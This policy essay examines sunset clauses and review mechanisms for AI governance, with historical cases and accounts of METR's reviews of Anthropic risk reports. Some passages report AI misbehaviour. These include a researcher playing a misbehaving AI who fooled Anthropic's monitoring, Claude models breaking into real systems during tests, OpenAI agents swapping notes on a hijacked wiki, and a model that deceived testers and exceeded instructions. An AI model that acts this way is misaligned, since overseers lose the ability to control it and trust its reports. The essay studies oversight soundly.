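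Some kinds of evidence would change the grades in any row. The detection grade would rise if outsiders could run their own tests, and the judgement grade would rise if an independent panel had said in advance what would change its mind. Authority would get a higher grade if a body had overruled even one decision, and enforcement would get one if a body had made a resisting party obey. A successful trial switch to a substitute would raise the replacement grade. The time grade depends on how long a practice correction takes compared with the best estimate of when lock-in might come. Failures in the same trials would lower the grades. The last column lists the changes that would matter most for each arrangement.

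| Settlement | Detection | Judgement | Authority | Enforcement | Replacement | Time | What would most change these judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies under national law | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good | Poor | Up if a law let a regulator stop all the companies at once; down if one company pulled far ahead |
| One national project | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Partial | Up if courts and legislators had their own experts inside; down if its systems obeyed one leader |
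| Project shared by several states | Partial | Partial | Good | Poor | Poor | Partial | Up if no host country could run the system alone; down if the agency could pay for itself |
| Treaty halting superintelligence | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good | Good | Up if neither superpower could block a finding against itself; down if small clusters became dangerous |
| Limits that rise in steps | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial | Up if governments named a judge and a penalty; down if companies learned to cheat the yardstick |
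| Temporary guardian | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Up if outside powers set the leaving date and held something the guardian could not replace |

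## Writing sunset clauses that work

A guardian who promises to step down "when it is safe" can stay for ever without breaking his word. A *sunset clause* takes that decision away from him by ending a law, power or institution on a set date or when a set condition is met, unless somebody renews it. Renewal requires a positive decision, called *reauthorisation*, so the arrangement ends if people cannot agree or do not vote.

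In his Forethought essay on making the future better, MacAskill recommends that any major new law or institution need reauthorising after a fixed period, such as 20 years. He thinks this is most useful for questions people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as which rights AI systems should have, who may use the resources of space, and how to govern a project to build AGI.

Whoever drafts a sunset clause has to decide what expires and when, who may renew it, by what majority and on what evidence, and what happens if nobody acts. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison disagreed in 1790 about what should happen if nobody acts, and their disagreement is a good introduction to the other decisions.

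### Jefferson's 19 years

On 6 September 1789 Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation cannot bind the next with its debts or laws. He used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and he rounded this up to 19 years as the length of a generation. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires naturally after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

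Jefferson anticipated the objection that a new generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that the power of repeal is not equivalent to a time limit, because people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the legislature, and bribery corrupts it. With a time limit, a law's supporters must win a vote to renew it, rather than just block a repeal.

Madison replied on 4 February 1790. He feared that a government which ended every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, that each renewal would stir up factions, and that a late renewal would leave the country with no government at all. He thought expiry would be just as harmful for ordinary laws, because most property rights depend on them. As the date approached, people would stop investing and the shrewd would take advantage of everyone else. Afterwards, those who wanted the old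 property rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. He added that some debts, such as those from the War of Independence, paid for things that later generations enjoy. He proposed instead that people be taken to accept a law if they could object to it and don't.

Madison's solution works only where people really can change the law, and Jefferson doubted that they could. But Jefferson was thinking of laws that hold people down and Madison of laws that people rely on, and each was largely right about the kind he had in mind.

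Jefferson's rule, which sets a law's lifespan by how long half the adults take to die, works poorly today. In a rich country, that would now take more than 30 years. If medicine ended ageing, laws would almost never expire under his rule, perhaps just as AI was changing everything else faster than ever.

### Powers and safeguards

Jefferson later benefited from a sunset clause. In 1798 the Federalists, who controlled Congress, passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious writing against the government. Prosecutors used it against editors who supported Jefferson. The Federalists had set the act to expire on 3 March 1801, the last day of John Adams's term as president, so that their opponents could not use it against them if they lost the next election. They did lose, and the act expired on schedule. Jefferson took office the next day and did not need Congress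 to repeal it.

The American ban on assault weapons also expired on schedule, although a majority of senators had voted to renew it. In September 1994 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on making many semi-automatic weapons, and magazines holding more than ten rounds, for civilians. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the amended bill, which failed by 90 votes to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote on one, and the ban lapsed on 13 September 2004.

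The deadline Congress set also arrived before anyone could tell whether the ban worked. Owners could keep and sell what they already had, including tens of millions of large magazines. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, thought that its effects on gun violence had probably been small so far, and that it was too early for a firm verdict because the old stock would take years to run down.

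Most rules both restrict people and protect them. Editors regained a freedom when the Sedition Act expired. The expiry of the weapons ban removed a safeguard from the people it protected, although anyone who wanted such a weapon would say that he had regained a freedom too. A drafter can often decide how to treat a rule by asking what irreversible things somebody could do on the first day after it expired. Editors could print insults once the Sedition Act lapsed, but Congress could have passed another one the following week. If a ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model lapsed, a company could publish them that day, and renewing the ban would not undo the release.

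Safeguards sometimes lapse when hardly anyone wants them to. A 2015 law lets American companies share warnings about cyberattacks without risking antitrust suits. It expired on 30 September 2025, as a budget dispute shut down much of the federal government, and stayed lapsed for six weeks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal.

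Suppose a safeguard has a 10 per cent risk of lapsing by accident each time it comes up for renewal. If legislators have to renew it every two years, it faces ten renewals in 20 years, counting the one at the end, and its chance of surviving them all is:

0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent

If they have to renew it every five years, it faces only four:

0.9⁴ = 66 per cent

For a safeguard to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals, its risk of lapsing at each one would have to be about 1 per cent. This assumes that the risks are independent and that a lapse is final. In practice, legislators often repair a lapse within weeks, but that is long enough for someone to publish a model's weights.

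An accidental lapse is welcome when a law grants a power that nobody should hold for long. By the same figures, requiring renewal every two years would give the power a 65 per cent chance of ending within 20 years through carelessness alone. Short terms and automatic expiry therefore suit powers, but a safeguard against irreversible harm should normally stay in force until somebody votes to change it, with a duty to review it regularly. For this reason, MacAskill's advice to make all major new laws temporary seems too broad.

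### Who may renew a power, and what they need to know

A sunset date does little to restrain someone who can postpone it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and he and his successors kept renewing it for more than 45 years.

American states tried giving the decision to legislators. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within five years 35 other states had passed similar laws. These laws typically closed each agency they covered on a set date unless the legislature voted to keep it. In 1982, Common Cause, which had campaigned for the laws, found that states had closed about one in five of the roughly 1,500 agencies they had reviewed. But many of these were minor licensing boards, and the reviews took a lot of time. By 1990, about a third of the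 36 states had repealed their laws or stopped using them.

Texas kept its sunset law, and a permanent commission with its own staff reviews most agencies about once every 12 years. By the commission's count, the legislature has abolished more than 90 agencies since 1977, although in more than half of those cases it moved some of the agency's work to another body. This is a much better record than most states have, and the expert staff probably helps.

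Even in Texas, the deadline has given politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back a bill that would have kept the Texas Medical Board going, to force a special session on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use. Texas needed the board to license its doctors, so the legislature came back in July and extended it. Two years later, legislators failed to renew the board that licenses plumbers. Governor Greg Abbott kept it open with emergency powers he still held because of Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

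The people who vote on a renewal also need to know what they are renewing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set 16 sections of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It then extended the other two, along with a related power from 2004, six times between 2009 and 2019. For much of that period, the government used one of these sections to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything, and many members of Congress who voted for renewal did not know about it.

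In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme. The following January, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. When the section next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection before extending the rest. The expiry date had achieved nothing in 2011, when few people knew the facts, but it forced a decision in 2015. The three remaining powers lapsed in March 2020, although agents may still use them in investigations that began before then.

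Jacob Gersen, an American legal scholar, made the best-known general case for such laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that they especially suit newly recognised risks, because a legislature can act on what little it knows, then vote again when it knows more and reconsider anything it did in a panic. He also thought that temporary laws shift some power from the executive to the legislature, because officials have to ask for renewal. He accepted that repeated votes take up time and give lobbyists more opportunities, but did not think this made temporary laws worse on the whole.

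The phone records case is a problem for the part of this argument that relies on learning, because officials got their renewals while hiding the collection from most of the public. Repeated lobbying is another drawback. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, and the companies that benefited had to lobby for each extension. Gersen's argument is strongest where the law requires officials to publish their evidence well before the vote. The law could bar the legislature from renewing if officials miss that deadline.

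### Majorities that make renewal harder or easier

South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to extend as time passes. A majority of the National Assembly can extend it once, for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60 per cent. In 2004 the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed raising the threshold further, to 70 and then 80 per cent. The council of the imaginary twelve-state agency could use rising thresholds for any emergency power it grants. The first renewal might need seven votes, the second eight, the third nine, and all later ones ten. From the fourth renewal on, any three states could end the power by not voting to renew it.

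That would be a bad rule for a safeguard, because any three states that wanted to race could end it just as easily. The United Nations Security Council found a way round a similar problem in 2015, when it agreed to lift sanctions on Iran under a nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could help restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the rule restored the sanctions legally but did not ensure that every state complied.

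MIRI's draft treaty could use the same device for emergency cuts in its ceiling on training runs. Those cuts now lapse unless the United States and China both approve them. If a cut stood until both voted to cancel it, neither could restore the old ceiling by withholding its vote. But either could also keep a mistaken cut in force that way. A reasonable compromise might be to let the cut stand for a year, which is long enough to investigate and would limit the damage from a mistake.

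### How much can change in three years

Legislators usually pick round numbers of years. Whether three years is a short time depends on how fast the thing they are regulating changes. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures this by a model's *time horizon*, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that lasts, three years holds ten doublings:

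36 months / 3.6 months = 10

2¹⁰ = 1,024

The longest time horizon METR has measured for a public model is about 27 hours. A thousand times that would be nearly 14 years of full-time work. The trend may not last. In early 2025, METR's estimate of the doubling time was about seven months, and at that rate the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 35 in three years. A task that takes a thousand times as long is also not a thousand times as dangerous. Still, officials would probably write different rules for AI that can do years of work than for AI that can do a few days' work.

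Shorter terms help less than one might expect. At METR's current rate, a one-year term would still allow a tenfold increase between votes. To limit the increase to fourfold, a legislature would have to vote about every seven months, which would make accidental lapses very likely.

MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. If AI systems do most of the world's thinking, the amount of computation is a better measure of how much has happened than the number of years. Imagine that an agency's charter lasts until the world has used 1,000 units of AI computing. The world uses 10 units in the first year, and yearly use doubles after that. The total reaches 630 after six years and passes 1,000 during the seventh. If yearly use quadruples instead, the charter expires early in the fifth year. A 20-year limit would end the charter on the same date in both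 cases.

A sunset clause that takes effect at a set computing total needs a trustworthy count, and the people with the largest data centres can tamper with it. An agency that wants to keep a power could hide some of its computing, and a company that wants a restriction to end could run pointless calculations to raise the total. Drafters can reduce the first risk by making the power expire on a fixed date or at the computing total, whichever comes first. The second risk is another reason not to make safeguards expire automatically.

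### The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The draft would have blocked states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use the models.

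Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office named some of the laws this would affect, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The document also said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois for the most advanced models. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

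The draft was right to make expiry the default. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their power to regulate, and companies that preferred a single national rule would have to persuade Congress to renew it. But the time limit did not win over the critics. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" and said it would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. At METR's rate, ten doublings would have passed before the states could act. By then, the states might also have lost the staff and experience needed to enforce anything, and the companies would have had three years to lobby for an extension.

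The sunset period never began. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they developed from the June framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the Act still aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. On 17 September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

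By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that neither this version nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. Six months earlier, the compromise between the parties had been a temporary override. A bill can change sooner than any sunset clause in it would require, although none of these bills has become law so far.

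### Intelsat's interim agreement

Madison worried about what would happen if an arrangement ended before its replacement was ready. The countries that set up Intelsat, the satellite consortium, dealt with this by tying the end of the first agreement to the start of the second.

They signed the first in August 1964, when the United States had the rockets and most of the expertise. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, began with 61 per cent of the votes. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17 per cent in total, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion, so Comsat was sure to keep just over half. Other governments did not want to accept that for ever. MacAskill argues that they were more willing to join because the arrangement was temporary.

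The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) set a timetable for replacing the interim arrangements. A committee of the members had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report representing "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970. The interim agreement also required the new one to stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect what members had invested, and give all members a chance to influence policy.

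The interim agreement had no expiry date and stayed in force until its replacement took effect, so nobody risked losing the satellites if diplomats were slow. Diplomats opened the definitive agreement for signature on 20 August 1971. Two-thirds of the interim members, holding two-thirds of the shares, had to approve it before it could take effect. It came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), more than three years after the target. The new agreement tied each member's investment to how much it used the system, limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board, and in time replaced Comsat as manager with Intelsat's own staff.

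This was a real transfer of power without a crisis, but it is a less encouraging precedent for AI than it looks. The United States gave up its majority in a telephone and television business, and kept its rockets, its army and a large share of the votes. A state that led a superintelligence project might be giving up the most powerful position anyone has ever held. If the interim agreement lasted until everyone accepted a new one, that state could keep its position just by prolonging the negotiations.

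### Finke on when to lift limits on AI

A sunset clause is harder to write for an AI limit, because members may eventually want the agreement to end but cannot yet say when that would be safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at earlier treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer and finds that none of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke considers a case in which the NATO countries and China have agreed to a ceiling on the computing used to train AI. The ceiling would rise in steps as members met certain conditions. The paper compares possible conditions by whether they track the actual risk, whether members can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent.

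A fixed date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but Finke gives it a low grade for accuracy because reaching a date isn't evidence that AI has become safer. Companies that expected the limits to end could also spend the last year preparing to race. Waiting for a period without AI accidents is a little better. But a country that wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose, and a good record under the limits may be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

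Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's readiness would track the risk best, though nobody has an agreed way to measure it. The paper describes one promising measure, in which paid testers try to make a model produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. If a treaty's limits had been set to end on the first result, they would have ended a few days too early.

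So Finke would postpone the decision. The limits would take effect at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the member states could not agree to those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Finke borrows the two stages from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they had agreed on any cuts. Finke would impose the limits first, because AI develops much faster.

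This makes sense given how little anyone knows, but the default seems wrong. If the members can't agree on either the conditions or an extension, a five-year agreement presumably ends after five years. A country that wanted to race would only have to reject every proposal and wait. At METR's rate, five years allows nearly 17 doublings, a factor of about 100,000. The limits would slow this, but companies could use much of the delay to prepare.

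The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons offers a better model. It came into force in 1970 and required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the members would decide whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately. In 1995 the members made it permanent. An AI treaty could likewise have its members choose by majority between accepting the proposed conditions and keeping the limits for two more years. Alternatively, if they failed to decide, the ceiling could rise by one small step instead of disappearing.

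Finke would let the agreement end because states may refuse to sign something they can't get out of, which is a fair concern. A separate right to withdraw, which Finke also includes, would meet part of it. Making an agreement permanent can also reduce some members' leverage. Once the nuclear treaty had no end date, countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers were slow to disarm.

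### Two clauses for the agency

If the twelve-state agency's sole right to train the largest models simply expired, any company could start training one the next day, so the drafter should separate that right from the limits on training. The exclusive right could last two years, or until the agency had used a set amount of computing, and each renewal could require a larger majority of the council. The limits and the inspectors would remain whether or not the right was renewed. If it was not, national laboratories could train models under the same limits. They would need chips and trained staff ready beforehand, or the council would feel forced to renew.

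The rule against helping with research on dangerous viruses should also be split in two. A narrow ban on helping anyone make a virus more dangerous should stay until the council votes to change it. The wider refusal, which delayed the vaccines, could expire after a year unless the staff showed an independent panel that it prevented something the narrow ban did not. That would move the burden of proof from the vaccine researchers to the staff, who would have to compare the model with and without the wider rule to keep it. They might choose tests that favoured the rule, so the panel would need access to both versions of the model.

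## Making reviews find errors and change decisions

The panel that judges the agency's rule on viruses would be conducting a review. Most laws and treaties that allow for their own mistakes rely on reviews more than on expiry dates. A *review clause* requires someone to examine how an arrangement is working, but it doesn't by itself end or change it. A government can therefore comply by commissioning a report and ignoring it.

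In one medical trial, a review did change a decision. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. An American trial tested whether the drugs saved lives, and an independent board monitored deaths in each group during the trial. In April 1989 the board found that patients on two of the drugs were dying faster, and the organisers stopped giving them. That August they reported that 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on dummy pills.

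The board could do this because the trial's designers had decided beforehand to settle the question by counting deaths. The board also saw the raw figures, and the drugs' makers could not dismiss it. It reported its finding to people who had to act on it, and they published it within months. A review of an AI settlement needs all of these conditions. It also needs protection for dissenters inside the organisation, who often know about a fault before any reviewer does.

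### Failure criteria and raw evidence

The agency's panel could announce, before seeing any results, that the wider refusal should be dropped if removing it gets expert testers no closer to a weapon. If the panel waits, the staff can look at the results and then argue that a different measure was the important one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains new thresholds for two of the dangers it covers, automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold as it learns more. But when it changes a threshold and reports in the same document that the new one hasn't been crossed, readers should ask whether the old one would have been.

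A criterion can also stop working even if no one changes it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. Models did so well that the tests could no longer measure how much they were improving.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing before there is much to audit. This is a strong objection to a review that declares a model safe, but a weaker one to a review that looks for particular mistakes,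 because a reviewer can find an error in a survey without a complete science of AI risk.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's summary of an internal survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". It expected Anthropic to correct the public version. METR agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it based this partly on its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report.

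Sometimes an organization finds its own errors because an outsider is going to see the raw evidence. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR.

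Reviewers can learn still more by trying things for themselves. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. If the software had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have detected the plan almost immediately, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same. A description of the software could not have revealed either fact. If a review cites only documents written by the organisation under review, the reviewers probably never saw the raw evidence.

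### METR's October review of Anthropic

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the claim in Anthropic's August report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

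Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

It may sound like a quibble to accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, but the doubt about detection takes away much of the reassurance. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment always clears a company whose risk is low. If the assessment would catch a high risk 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of high risk to:

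(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1 per cent

If an assessment would catch a high risk only 30 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a high risk to 7.2 per cent, so the assessment is hardly better than none.

METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken with time. Limited ability stops being a good reason to think models are safe once more capable ones arrive, and METR itself estimates that the length of the tasks models can do is doubling every few months.

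Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the company left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But the company could still redact confidential facts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

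In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told different readers. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that it was plausible the true figure exceeded 2.

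Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair in a race, and METR at least had the right to reveal that they existed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For an earlier report on sabotage, METR (2026) had also read the unredacted text and judged whether Anthropic's cuts were reasonable. Such a review is probably the best anyone can do with real secrets, though the public must then trust the reviewer instead of the company.

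A company can also publish nothing. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that OpenAI's AI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to swap notes on their tasks, and that OpenAI seems to have known for months without disclosing it. If the public keeps learning of faults from outsiders, the company's own reports are leaving them out.

### Who can dismiss the reviewer?

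Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. METR also discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to stand aside if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor.

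METR's harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that friendship has not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR could tell Anthropic in October that its case was far from adequate, but the company had no obligation to act.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, which is an advantage, but the supervisors' own managers at the regulator can. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and the New York Fed fired her in May 2012. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change the finding, and the New York Fed denied that the firing was connected to it. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

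Reviewers of an AI project would therefore need fixed terms and a budget that neither the project nor an annoyed minister could cut, and someone outside their chain of command should have to approve any dismissal. An outsider who suspects that reviewers are under pressure can check who leaves after a critical finding and whether the next findings are milder.

### The model OpenAI did not release

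On 28 September 2026, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over the model's predecessor, especially on tasks without human help. The fault therefore lay in its ability to work alone, which was meant to be its main selling point.

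This review changed a decision even though it lacked several of the conditions for a good review. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. The timing probably helped a great deal, because the tests came before a launch that someone had to approve, and the company could decide that same day not to launch. METR's October review assessed models as they had been three months earlier, and no pending decision depended on it.

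The case doesn't prove that OpenAI would stop every unsafe model. People outside the company can see the releases it cancels but not the warnings it overrules, and the New York Times had reported that executives dismissed some earlier in the year. Shelving a product also doesn't remove the danger from a model the company may still have, though Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. The commercial cost was limited too, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But OpenAI gave its testers a good reason to keep reporting what they find when it cancelled a flagship launch because of their findings.

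### Three dismissals

Eleven days later, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals may have given its staff a reason to keep quiet. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

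The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that trains advanced AI has secrets worth protecting, and somebody with good motives can mishandle them. But the evidence that would settle the dispute is mostly confidential, so colleagues must guess what happened, and the cautious ones will assume the worst. This matters most when few people know about a fault. Suppose five engineers know that a safety test is broken, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of saying so. The chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per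 cent. If a dispute like this one cuts each engineer's chance to 20 per cent, the combined chance falls to 67 per cent, even if the dismissals were justified.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some of these people. If an employee who assesses the risk of critical safety incidents reports a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the developer may not punish them for it. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone at the company with the authority to deal with the problem, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. A company that invites evaluators in should therefore write down what staff may tell them, and let an outsider decide whether someone broke the rules before it dismisses anyone. If staff raise fewer objections internally but incidents don't decline, staff have probably learned to keep quiet.

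### Review duties in the EU and California

The best-known duties to review AI law are in Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, and in SB 53.

| Law | Who reviews | What they review | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | Every year | Findings go to Parliament and the Council of member states |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Gaps in the high-risk areas, transparency duties and supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | A report, with proposals if necessary |
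| EU AI Act | European Commission | The whole Act, including whether it needs a new EU agency | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | A public report, with a proposal where appropriate |
| SB 53 | Each large developer | Its own safety framework | At least once a year | Updates as appropriate; it must publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| SB 53 | California's Department of Technology | Which models and companies the law covers | By 1 January 2027, then every year | Recommendations to the legislature |

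The yearly European review is the most powerful because the Commission can itself add uses to the high-risk list unless Parliament or the Council objects. Changing the list of banned practices requires new legislation. Article 112 also requires the Commission's AI Office to develop an objective method for evaluating levels of risk. If the Office ties particular findings to particular changes, the method could supply the triggers that Kolt and colleagues found missing from the Act.

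The larger reviews will come late, and there may still be little to examine. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, until December 2027. The Commission will have only about eight months' experience of those duties when its first four-yearly reports are due.

SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. But each company reviews its own framework every year, and the law doesn't require an outside auditor to check a company's conclusion that its framework is fine.

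Neither law requires legislators to respond to the reviewers. American transport law has a better model. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and must give reasons for rejecting any part of it. The Board can't force anyone to follow its advice, but it can cite every refusal after the next crash. Without a duty to respond, successive reviews tend to repeat the same recommendation.

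A company's promise to respond is weaker still, because the company can rewrite it. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, complains that Anthropic's current safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change may be right for a company with reckless rivals, but a reviewer who finds too little assurance now has no commitment to hold the company to.

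### Dates and triggers

All the reviews in the table happen on fixed dates. A drafter could instead require a review after a specific event, such as an accident or a model reaching a certain level of ability. SB 53 uses both methods. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

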